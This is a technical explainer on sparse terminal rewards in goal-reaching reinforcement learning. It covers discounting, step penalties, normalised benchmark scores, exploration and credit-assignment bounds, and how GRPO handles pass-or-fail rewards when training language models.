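# Sparse terminal rewards and normalised scores in goal-reaching tasks

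## What is a sparse terminal reward, and how is reaching a goal scored?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many of the problems researchers use are goal-reaching tasks, such as getting a robot arm to touch a target, a walking robot to find its way through a maze, or a game character to reach the end of a level. The simplest reward for such a task is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This is a sparse terminal reward. Promising and hopeless attempts receive the same reward until the end of the attempt. A dense reward varies from step to step, for example with the distance left to the goal.

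A sparse reward is easy to write down because the designer only has to define what counts as solving the task, usually by a rule such as "within a distance δ of the goal" (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019, *Keeping Your Distance*). Learning from such a reward in a practical amount of time is often much harder.

### A robot in a maze

Suppose a program, called the agent, controls a robot that has to cross a maze. At each time step the agent observes a state (the robot's position), chooses an action (a move in one of four directions) and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, which may involve chance. An episode is one attempt at the maze, from the starting position until the robot gets out, fails for good or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

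Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that comes t steps into the episode by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the maze and the policy. These terms follow the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a maze robot as an example.

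### Three ways to reward the crossing

Three conventions are common for the maze robot.

- Goal reward: 1 on arrival at the exit, 0 on every other step.
- Step penalty: −1 on every step until the robot reaches the exit.
- Distance reward: on every step, minus the distance between the robot and the exit.

All three are in current use, sometimes within the same library. Farama's *Point Maze*, a documentation page for a library of simulated robot tasks, describes a ball that earns a reward of 1 within half a metre of its target and 0 elsewhere. Farama's *Reach*, from the same library, describes a robot arm that gets −1 until its gripper is within five centimetres of the target, and 0 there. Both tasks also have a dense version, in which the reward depends on the distance to the target.

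The step penalty is effectively a sparse reward because every step before the exit earns the same amount, even though that amount is not zero. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it an extreme form of sparse reward because the reward never changes and episodes differ only in their totals.

With discounting, the goal reward and the step penalty rank all policies in the same order. Write T for the number of steps the robot takes to reach the exit, with T infinite if it never gets there. Under the goal reward, the discounted return of an episode is γ^T, which is 0 when T is infinite. Under the step penalty it is

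−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the same closed form for the best possible policy on a line, with the distance to the goal in place of T. Now take expected values. The goal reward gives a policy the value E[γ^T], and the step penalty gives it (E[γ^T] − 1) / (1 − γ). The second number is the first one shifted and multiplied by a positive constant, so whichever policy has the larger E[γ^T] wins under both. (Authors differ by one step on when discounting starts. That multiplies E[γ^T] by a constant and changes no ranking.)

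Without discounting, the goal reward yields 1 for every escape, however slow, so its expected value is the probability of escaping. The step penalty still favours faster escapes, because it yields −T for an escape that takes T steps.

| Outcome of the episode | Goal reward, γ = 0.99 | Step penalty, γ = 0.99 | Goal reward, γ = 1 | Step penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after 20 steps | 0.818 | −18.2 | 1 | −20 |
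| Exit after 100 steps | 0.366 | −63.4 | 1 | −100 |
| Never exits | 0 | −100 | 0 | −∞ |

Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a designer rewards a maze robot with +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and finds that the robot doesn't improve. A robot that eventually escapes every time already earns the highest possible return, so the reward does not favour a shorter route.

### Where the agreement stops

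Even when both discounted rewards rank two policies in the same order, it may not be the order the designer wanted. Suppose the maze has a long safe corridor, which always leads to the exit in 100 steps, and a shortcut past a staircase. The shortcut takes 20 steps, but half the time the robot falls down the stairs and stays there. With γ = 0.99, the expected return under the goal reward is 0.366 for the corridor and 0.5 × 0.818 = 0.409 for the shortcut. Under the step penalty, it is −63.4 for the corridor and −59.1 for the shortcut. Both rewards therefore rank the shortcut higher, even though it fails in half of its episodes.

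Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, analysed this kind of trap, using the examples of staircases for indoor robots and steep slopes for outdoor ones. They showed that with the step penalty and no discounting, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, and that neither discounted reward guarantees this. They explained that discounting makes an agent optimistic about uncertain outcomes. The curve γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a very late arrival scores only slightly less than a late one, and the chance of a very early arrival can outweigh the risk of never arriving.

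Discounting can also be read as a risk of breakdown. If the robot breaks down with probability 1 − γ at every step, then γ^T is the probability that it is still running when it arrives after T steps, so maximising E[γ^T] maximises its chance of getting out before a breakdown. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, from ICLR Blogposts, extends the idea beyond mazes. It adds two absorbing states, which an agent can enter but never leave, and turns maximising any discounted return into maximising the probability of ending in one of them rather than the other.

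All of this assumes that a robot that never reaches the goal keeps being penalised forever, but real experiments have time limits. If the episode stops after 150 steps, a fall down the stairs gives a return of −150 instead of minus infinity. Without discounting, the shortcut then averages (−20 − 150) / 2 = −85, which beats the corridor's −100. If the fall ends the episode, the problem is worse, because the robot can stop the penalties early by jumping. Vasan and colleagues avoid the problem by letting only success end an episode. When time runs out, they move the robot to a new starting position, add a penalty for the reset and keep counting. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then needs 25 steps has a return of −385.

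The distance reward can disagree with the other two even without traps or time pressure. Suppose episodes last at most 200 steps and end on arrival. A robot that stands against a wall one metre from the exit for the whole episode collects about −200. A robot that walks the 100-step corridor at an average distance of four metres from the exit gets out but collects −400, so the robot that never leaves the maze has the higher return. The dense reward in Farama's maze task is the exponential of minus the distance, which is always positive, and it can also give failure the higher return near the target. If the episode ends on arrival, a ball that stays 0.6 metres away for 100 steps collects about 55, whereas a ball that rolls in collects at most 1 on its last step and then nothing.

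### The reward in training and the score in evaluation

So far the reward has been used both to guide learning and to rank the resulting policies. Researchers usually train with one number, the training reward, and report another, the evaluation score. For goal-reaching tasks, the evaluation score is most often the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the whole task.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-reaching, defines the agent's objective as a discounted sum that counts arrival at the goal, which favours short routes. It scores each method by its average success rate over five start-and-goal pairs per task, regardless of how quickly the successful runs finish. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, notes that many benchmarks report success as 0 or 1 and builds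 the training reward on −1 per step and 0 at the goal. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the same values for AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and then ends, and the paper subtracts 1 from every reward during training.

In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state, so all comparisons stay the same. When episodes differ in length, the constant is added a different number of times in each, which can change the best policy. If we add 1 to every reward in the undiscounted maze, a robot that escapes after T steps has a return of T + 1, so the best policy is to delay escaping. Subtracting 1 instead gives a return of 1 − T, which favours escaping quickly. A change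 of reward convention between training and evaluation therefore needs checking, even when the two conventions seem to differ only in scale.

The staircase shows how far apart the two numbers can be. An agent that learns perfectly from either discounted reward takes the shortcut and has a success rate of 50%, although the corridor would have given it 100%. Someone who sees only the success rate might conclude that the algorithm failed to learn, even though it found the best policy for its reward.

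*DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, compares agents in an ant maze by their total reward per episode and separately reports how often each one reached the goal in 30 test episodes. One agent often earned a reasonable reward but never reached the goal. Unlike the success rate, the reward in that task depends on how far from the goal the robot starts.

A score separate from the reward also allows a fair comparison between agents that learned from different rewards, whose returns are not in the same units. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target under three rewards: the step penalty, a distance reward with a bonus inside the target, and a reward of 1 for every step spent inside the target. They then measured how many steps each of the 90 policies took to reach the target. The policies trained on the step penalty reached it about three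 times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard version, although their learning curves had risen more slowly. On the hard version, they even collected more of the distance reward than the policies trained on it.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, left reward out of their measurements for a similar reason. They wanted to know which reward teaches a given target behaviour fastest, and a reward function with larger numbers produces larger totals even when the agent behaves no better. Instead, they counted how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. They found that rewards with the same best policy differed greatly in how quickly an agent learned from them. So although the discounted goal reward and the step penalty have the same best policy, an agent may find it faster with one than with the other.

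### Offline learning and the normalised score

Some of the benchmarks above belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment during training. For the maze robot, the dataset would be a log of earlier journeys, perhaps made by another robot or to different destinations. While training, the robot cannot try turnings that are not in the log, but it may not need to find the exit by chance, because some logged journeys may already lead there or can be combined into a route that does. After training, the policy is evaluated in the environment, usually a simulator.

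Returns from different environments come in different units, and researchers who want to put them in one table usually rescale them. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, the offline benchmark that introduced AntMaze, use the formula

normalised score = 100 × (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference).

The low reference is the average return of a policy that acts at random, and the high reference is that of an expert or, in some environments, an estimate of the maximum possible score. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula, with undiscounted returns. Suppose that in the maze, under the step penalty, a random policy averages −180, an expert −20 and the trained robot −60. Then

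100 × (−60 − (−180)) / (−20 − (−180)) = 100 × 120 / 160 = 75.

For AntMaze, the raw score is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the two reference scores are 0 and 1, so the normalised score is the success rate in per cent. The same robot scores 100 if it gets out every time.

Anyone who trains an agent on such a task or reads its score faces three questions. What can the agent learn from a reward that stays the same until it first reaches the goal? What is partial completion worth, when a robot that stops one turn short of the exit gets the same 0 as one that never moved? And what information is lost when scores are put on a common scale, if the same robot with the same policy can score 75 or 100 depending on whether the raw score counts steps or arrivals?

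## How much does an agent learn when the only reward comes at the goal?

A sparse terminal reward makes learning difficult in two ways. First, every episode gets the same reward until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent has to find the goal through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Second, after a success, it has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the goal, a problem known as credit assignment. In a hard maze, a robot may never reach the exit and so never have a success to learn from. Even in an easy maze, where it stumbles on the exit every few minutes, it may learn the route slowly because it still has to work out which turns helped.

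### Waiting for the first success

Write p for the hit rate, the probability that an episode under the current policy reaches the goal. Suppose that failures leave the policy unchanged, so that every episode has the same chance. The expected number E of episodes up to the first success then satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E,

because the agent always spends one episode and, with probability 1 − p, is back where it began. Solving for E gives 1/p. The wait also varies a great deal. After 1/p episodes there is still a 37% chance of having had no success, and it takes about 3/p episodes to be 95% sure of one. The same arithmetic applies to language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards, with one attempted answer as the episode.

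The wait for the first reward becomes very long when success needs many correct choices in a row. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. The only reward is a 1 at the far end. With 20 choices, an agent acting at random succeeds with probability 2^−20, or one in 1,048,576. Half of the episodes end after the first action and the average is about two actions, so the first success takes about 2.1 million actions. At 25 actions per second, that is 23 hours of continuous operation. With 30 choices, it is 2.7 years.

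Long routes are easier than this when a wrong move sets the robot back only one place. Random wandering then gets it through a 20-step corridor in about 400 moves. Whitehead (1991) analysed the cases in between, using idealised mazes in which a random move has a fixed chance of leading away from the goal. When moves away from the goal are more likely than moves towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the maze, which is the robot's greatest possible distance from the goal. If 55% of the moves that change this distance lead away from the goal, every ten extra steps of depth multiply the expected time by about seven. Whitehead expected many real tasks to be of this kind, and gave the example of a robot that builds an engine by fitting parts together at random.

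The exponent in 2^20 is the number of unknown choices between the starting position and the reward, so an agent that starts closer to the goal finds the reward sooner. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) applies this to the Blind Cliffwalk by starting training near the end of a recorded successful run and then moving the starting point back. The number of actions needed then grows quadratically rather than exponentially with the number of choices. In the ideal case, where the agent permanently learns a choice from one success, 20 choices take about 230 actions, made up of one mistake per choice on average and successful runs of 1, 2 and so on up to 20 steps. The method needs a demonstration and an environment that can restart from any point in it.

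Many benchmark tasks are also easier than the Cliffwalk. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) gives bounds on the experience needed that grow exponentially only with an "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead before random play separates good actions from bad ones. In many environments, an agent needs only to estimate how well random play does after each possible first action, with little or no further planning. On the Cliffwalk, that estimate is useless for a long time because random play succeeds only about once in half a million attempts, even after a correct first move.

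### What an agent can learn from failure

The 1/p calculation assumed that the agent learns nothing from failed episodes. Whether that is true depends on the learning algorithm and its initial values.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, stores a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The value estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action leads to reward r and next state s′, the one-step version of the algorithm changes one stored value:

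Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves. Suppose every value starts at 0 and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Until the agent first reaches the goal, r and the maximum are both 0, so every updated value is also 0. All actions stay tied, and the agent chooses among them at random no matter how many times it has failed. Whitehead's exponential bound applies to this situation.

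Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that giving a reward of −1 for every action, while keeping the starting values at 0, avoids the exponential growth in the number of actions. An agent that always takes an action with the highest current value then reaches a goal within O(n³) actions (at most a constant times n³), where n is the number of states. The result assumes that each action always has the same effect in a given state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

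To derive the bound, take γ = 1 and α = 1, and let U(s) be the highest value among the actions in s. Each update changes the chosen action's value from U(s) to −1 + U(s′), so the sum of all stored values changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s). Along the path to the goal, the U terms of successive steps cancel, and U is 0 at both ends. The number of actions taken therefore equals the total amount by which the stored values have fallen. (Actions that leave the agent in the same place need a small correction.) No value can fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal, which is at most n, and n states have at most n² distinct actions between them, so the total fall is at most n³.

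Real mazes usually have far fewer actions than n², so the limit is often much lower. The 20-choice Cliffwalk has 40 actions, each at most 21 steps from the goal, counting the action itself. If a fall returns the agent to the start without ending the episode, the agent first reaches the goal within 40 × 21 = 840 actions, compared with about 2.1 million for random play. If a fall ends the episode, the step penalty favours falling at once, as it did on the staircase.

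The −1 matters only in combination with the starting values. Koenig (1997) showed in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that the discounted goal reward gives the same O(n³) bound if the values start at 1 instead of 0. Both successful combinations use optimistic starting values, which are at least as high as the agent can achieve. When the agent tries an action without reaching the goal, that action's value tends to fall, which makes untried actions look better.

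The conversion in the previous section shows why an initial value of 0 can be optimistic under the step penalty but pessimistic under the goal reward. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0 under the goal reward corresponds to −100 under the step penalty, the return of a robot that never gets out. If Q-learning with the step penalty started from −100, each update would give −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, and the agent would wander at random as before.

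No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the maze can improve on the n³ growth in every case. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons built a family of mazes in which any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 steps if it tries the wrong actions first. They also showed that remembering a map can help a lot in particular mazes. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) extended their analysis to a variant of Q-learning that assumes the worst possible result of each action.

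All these guarantees depend on a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so lowering the value of a state the robot has visited can also lower the values of states it has never visited. Those values can then stop being optimistic before the robot has tried those states.

### Hit rates on simulated and real robots

For robots that learn with neural networks, the hit rate at the start of training is a more practical guide than a worst-case bound. Vasan and colleagues, who compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm (see the previous section), measured this rate directly.

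Vasan and colleagues trained the arm 30 times with each reward, using soft actor-critic (SAC) with the same settings throughout. The arm learned fastest with the distance reward, somewhat more slowly with the reward of 1 for each step inside the target, and slowest with the step penalty, where the runs also varied most. After training, the researchers tested every policy on 500 episodes. In these tests, the step-penalty policies were two to three times as fast as the others and stayed inside the target longer.

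Some of that advantage may come from the stopping rule. Under the step penalty, an episode ended only when the fingertip was in the target and almost at rest. Under the other two rewards, every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the policies learned often failed to slow down enough to meet that condition. Because the reward and the stopping rule changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

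The arm could learn from the step penalty because it often touched the target by accident. To find out how much this mattered, Vasan and colleagues had an untrained policy choose random actions for 20,000 steps and counted its target hits under different time limits, both for the arm and for a task in which a robot swings a ball into a cup. When they then trained agents with the same limits, the agents learned better in the settings with more initial hits. From these simulations they derived a rule of thumb that ten hits in 20,000 steps should be enough.

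The number depends on the training set-up, because a different memory or batch size would change how often the algorithm trains on a success. SAC stores recent experience in a replay memory, which here held 100,000 transitions (single steps, each recorded with its reward and next state). At ten hits per 20,000 steps, the memory holds about 50 successes. Each update uses 256 transitions drawn at random, so it includes an average of 256 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.128 successes, or about one every eight updates.

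They tried the rule on four real robots that learned from camera images with a reward of −1 per step. Two robot arms, UR5 and Franka, moved towards a target. The other two were small wheeled robots called Create, which looked for a green sticky note, and Vector, which looked for its charger.

| Robot | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 random steps | Training steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
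| Franka | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Franka | 6 s | 13.0 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Franka | 30 s | 7.8 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Create | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| UR5 | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Vector | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

All four robots learned their tasks, in five runs each. Vasan and colleagues chose time limits that would meet the ten-hit threshold, so the results support the claim that ten hits are enough in these settings. They are weaker evidence that a robot with fewer hits would fail.

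The Franka rows show why hits per step can be a better measure than hits per episode. The arm took 25 actions per second, so the three limits were 75, 150 and 750 steps. Dividing 20,000 steps by each limit gives the rough number of attempts, from which the hit rates per attempt work out to about 5%, 10% and 29%. The longest limit gave each attempt the best chance but produced the fewest hits, because failed attempts used up so many steps. At ten hits per 20,000 steps, all these tasks are far easier to explore than the 20-choice Cliffwalk, where random play would average about 0.01 hits over the same number.

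### Carrying the reward back to the start

After an agent first reaches the goal, it still has to learn which actions led there. One-step Q-learning is slow at this because each update looks only one step ahead. Suppose an agent on the Cliffwalk starts with all values at 0 and α = 1, and first reaches the goal in 20 steps. The first 19 actions earn no reward and lead to states whose values are still 0, so their updates change nothing. The last action earns the reward, and its value rises to 1. On the second success, the action before it leads to a state with value 1, so its own value becomes γ. The reward moves back one state per successful episode, so the first action gets a positive value only on the 20th success.

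The successes do become more frequent. After the first, the agent knows the last choice and has to guess only 19, so the next success takes 2^19 episodes on average. Adding up all 20 waits gives

2^20 + 2^19 + … + 2 = 2^21 − 2,

or about 2.1 million episodes before the agent has learned every choice. Half of them pass before the first success.

An agent can learn more from each success by storing its experience and replaying it repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues used the Cliffwalk to measure how much the order of replay matters. They first filled a replay memory with experience that contained a single success, which removed exploration from the problem, and then counted the updates Q-learning needed to learn the correct values. In *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019), which repeats the experiment with n = 13 to 16 choices, the agent fills the memory by carrying out all 2^n possible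 action sequences once. This gives 2^(n+1) − 2 transitions, only one of which has a reward.

With 16 choices there are 131,070 transitions. If the algorithm draws them at random, it takes 131,070 draws on average to find the rewarded one. The memory holds two copies of the correct transition before that, four copies of the one before that, and so on, so carrying the reward back to the first choice takes about 262,000 draws when α = 1. Working backwards from the goal takes 16 updates. Schaul and colleagues also found differences of several orders of magnitude between random order and an ideal order chosen with hindsight.

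A practical algorithm has no access to the ideal order, so Schaul and colleagues gave priority to transitions with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between a stored value and the value the update rule would now give it. After a success, the error is large at the step just before the goal, and as the algorithm corrects each value, a new error appears one step further back. This method beat random replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. The simplest version, which always replays the transition with the largest error, needs random or optimistic starting values. If all values start at 0, transitions without a reward appear to have no error, and the algorithm neglects them.

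### A signal that fades with distance

Even after the reward has travelled all the way back, discounting leaves very little difference between neighbouring states that are far from the goal. Under the goal reward, a state d steps away has value γ^d, and moving one step closer raises the value by

γ^d − γ^(d+1) = γ^d (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the values of states 500 and 501 steps from the goal differ by 0.00657 × 0.01, or about 0.00007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that each estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

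| Steps to the goal | Value | Advantage over being one step further away | Chance that the estimates rank the two states correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0037 | 60% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.00007 | 50.2% |

At 500 steps, the estimates are hardly better than chance. A neural network often makes similar errors for neighbouring states, and when it does, the errors partly cancel and the ranking is more reliable than the table suggests. Raising the discount factor also helps, but for a distance of 500 steps the gap peaks at γ = 0.998, where it is still only about 0.0007.

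Zhang's 2026 analysis of sparse rewards gives a more general account of the problem. It compares two ways of behaving that both earn −1 on every step from time t until a final time T. They differ only in their probabilities of being at the goal at time T, written p_s for the more successful behaviour and p_f for the other. Zhang shows that the difference between their values at time t is

γ^(T−t) (p_s − p_f).

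Suppose one behaviour is certain to succeed after 500 steps and the other is certain to fail. With γ = 0.99, their returns are −99.343 and −99.350, a difference of 0.0066 on a scale from −100 to 0. This equals the difference between taking 500 and 501 steps, because the comparison stops at T and failing adds only one step penalty. If the unsuccessful robot kept receiving −1 per step forever, the difference would be 100 times as large, but it would shrink with distance to the goal in the same way.

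The next part of the analysis compares this difference with the error in the learned values. Zhang assumes that part of the error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose width depends on a scale b, and treats the rest as fixed. The difference is larger than the error only if the random part falls within an interval twice as wide as the difference. Since the Gumbel curve is never higher than 1/(eb), the probability of this is at most

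(2 / (eb)) × γ^(T−t).

With b = 2, which is an error of roughly 2% of the scale, the limit is 30% at 20 steps from the goal and 0.24% at 500 steps.

The result depends on how similar the two behaviours are. If one of them could reach the goal much earlier than T, their values could differ by much more, and Zhang says the formula does not cover that case. Zhang also derives a second factor, e^−(T−t), by interpreting rewards as probabilities. That factor is the same for every action at a given time, so it cannot by itself make good and bad actions harder to tell apart. The analysis therefore identifies one way learning from distant rewards can fail, but does not show that it must. Zhang uses it to motivate RSIQL, which adds training rewards for intermediate progress.

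### Learning from recorded successes

An offline agent can avoid waiting for a first success because it learns from data that someone else has already collected. But the data must include the relevant steps, and a log of 10,000 random attempts at the 20-choice Cliffwalk has only about a 1% chance of containing a success.

An offline agent still has to solve credit assignment. The Cliffwalk experiment with a fixed replay memory was in effect an offline problem, because the memory contained the one success from the beginning and the algorithm still had to find it and carry its reward back to earlier states. When the logged journeys are long, value differences far from the goal are as small as they would be for an agent that explores for itself. Offline learning also adds a source of error, because the agent may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the data and cannot try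 the action to find out.

Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, provide some evidence that an agent can have useful experience and fail to learn from it. They trained agents with SAC, then used the recorded experience to train implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that compares only actions present in the data. Scores were normalised so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is SAC after 1.5 million steps. In three sparse-reward tasks with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, IQL raised the scores from 72 to 146, from 114 to 407 and from 211 to 850. Both approaches had a total budget of 1.05 million environment steps.

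The better policies came from experience that SAC had collected, so a lack of exploration cannot explain all of SAC's poor result. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Scores varied widely over the ten runs, and several standard errors exceeded 100. Su and colleagues could also use part of the budget to test several versions of the offline policy and keep the best. A score of 850 means a gain over a random policy 8.5 times as large as SAC's, which may still be small if SAC learned little.

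## What happens when language models are trained on pass-or-fail rewards?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the prompt plus the text already written, an action is the choice of the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. A program can check answers to many mathematics and programming problems by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on the code. The program gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, however close the failed answer was to passing.

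A pass-or-fail reward is a sparse terminal reward, so the model again has to find a success before it can learn from one. The most common training algorithm also needs failures, because it learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The model therefore learns as little from a problem it always solves as from one it never solves.

### How GRPO turns passes and fails into an update

The AI company DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the algorithm takes four steps.

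1. Sample a group of G answers from the current model.
2. Give each answer i a reward r_i of 0 or 1.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward r̄ and divide by the standard deviation s of its rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s.
4. Adjust the model to make every token of an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to A_i.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, s is 0 and the algorithm sets every advantage to 0. Practical versions also limit the size of each update and penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

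*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) explains why GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Ideally, an algorithm would compare the outcome of each action with the return expected just before that action. Older methods train a second network to estimate this expected return at every point in the answer. GRPO has no such network and uses the group's mean reward, which estimates the expected reward at the start of the answer. Without discounting, the return after any token is the final reward, so subtracting the group mean gives the same result for every token. If an answer passes because of one good step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the filler around that step just as strongly.

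Comparing answers corrects part of this. Suppose that n of the G answers pass, and that some habit, such as a particular shortcut, appears in a of the passes and b of the fails. The advantages of the answers that contain the habit add up to

√(n(G − n)) × (a/n − b/(G − n)).

A habit that is equally common in passing and failing answers is therefore neither strengthened nor weakened overall. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why GRPO can remove bad steps that sometimes occur in successful answers. Training a model only on its own successful answers would teach it those steps along with the good ones.

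In the previous section, Q-learning avoided aimless wandering by combining a reward of −1 per step with optimistic starting values. Changing the reward numbers does not help GRPO similarly. If passes earn 0 and fails earn −1, subtracting the mean gives the same advantages as before, and a group in which every attempt fails still gives the model nothing to learn from.

### The chance that a group carries a signal

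Let p be the model's hit rate on a prompt. All G answers pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, a formula that Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses to explain wasted computation. The chance that a group contains both outcomes, and so carries a signal, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Hit rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
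| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

When p is small, a group of G answers has roughly a G × p chance of being useful. Doubling the group size nearly doubles this chance, but each group then needs twice as many answers. With p = 0.001 and G = 8, getting the first useful group takes about 125 groups on average, or 1,000 answers, which is the same 1/p wait as before.

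### How the rescaling weights easy and hard problems

Suppose one answer out of eight passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 1/8, so the successful answer is 7/8 above it. The standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) = (√7)/8. Dividing each answer's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each failure −1/√7, or about −0.38. If four answers pass, each success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1.

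The next table sums the absolute values of the eight advantages in each group to show how much weight that group has in the update.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Total size | Total size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a group with one success from 44% to 66% of the weight of an evenly split group. This shifts training towards problems that the model almost never or almost always solves.

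Useful groups are still rare on hard problems, and the larger advantages only partly make up for this. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, worked out the average effect for a simple choice in which one of several actions is correct. GRPO weights a problem with hit rate p by √(p/(1 − p)), whereas the same update without dividing by the standard deviation would weight it by p. A problem with a 1% hit rate therefore gets a tenth of the weight of one with a 50% hit rate, instead of a fiftieth. A problem with a 90% hit rate gets three times the weight of the one at 50%.

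Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies grading errors. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a group of eight correct answers in which the grader wrongly fails one. That answer gets an advantage of −2.47, the same as if it had really been the only wrong answer. (The figure is 2.47 instead of 2.65 because the calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1.) If the grader makes independent mistakes on 2% of answers, 15% of all-correct groups contain at least one answer wrongly marked as a fail.

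### How often groups collapse

Uniform groups, in which all answers get the same reward, were common in Koyluoglu's 2026 experiments. These used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, the model failed 34.3% of the problems in all eight attempts and solved 17.1% in all eight. During training on randomly chosen problems, 62% of groups were uniform with 4 answers per group, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

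The model passed 39% of the time on the problems it saw in training, but 48% of the groups of eight attempts were uniform (all passes or all failures) because many problems had pass rates close to 0 or 1. If the pass rate had been 39% on every problem, only 2% of the groups would have been uniform.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe case, in which a model with about a billion parameters trained on 200 Python problems, using groups of four answers. Over the whole run, 83% of the answers received no reward, and in 74% of the groups every answer received the same reward. Learning stalled for about the first 600 steps.

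Uniform groups can become more common as training continues. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that on a set of mathematics problems with groups of eight, the share of steps with uniform groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a similar rise for agents that operate phone apps. A rising share can be a side effect of success, because a model that has mastered a problem also produces uniform groups.

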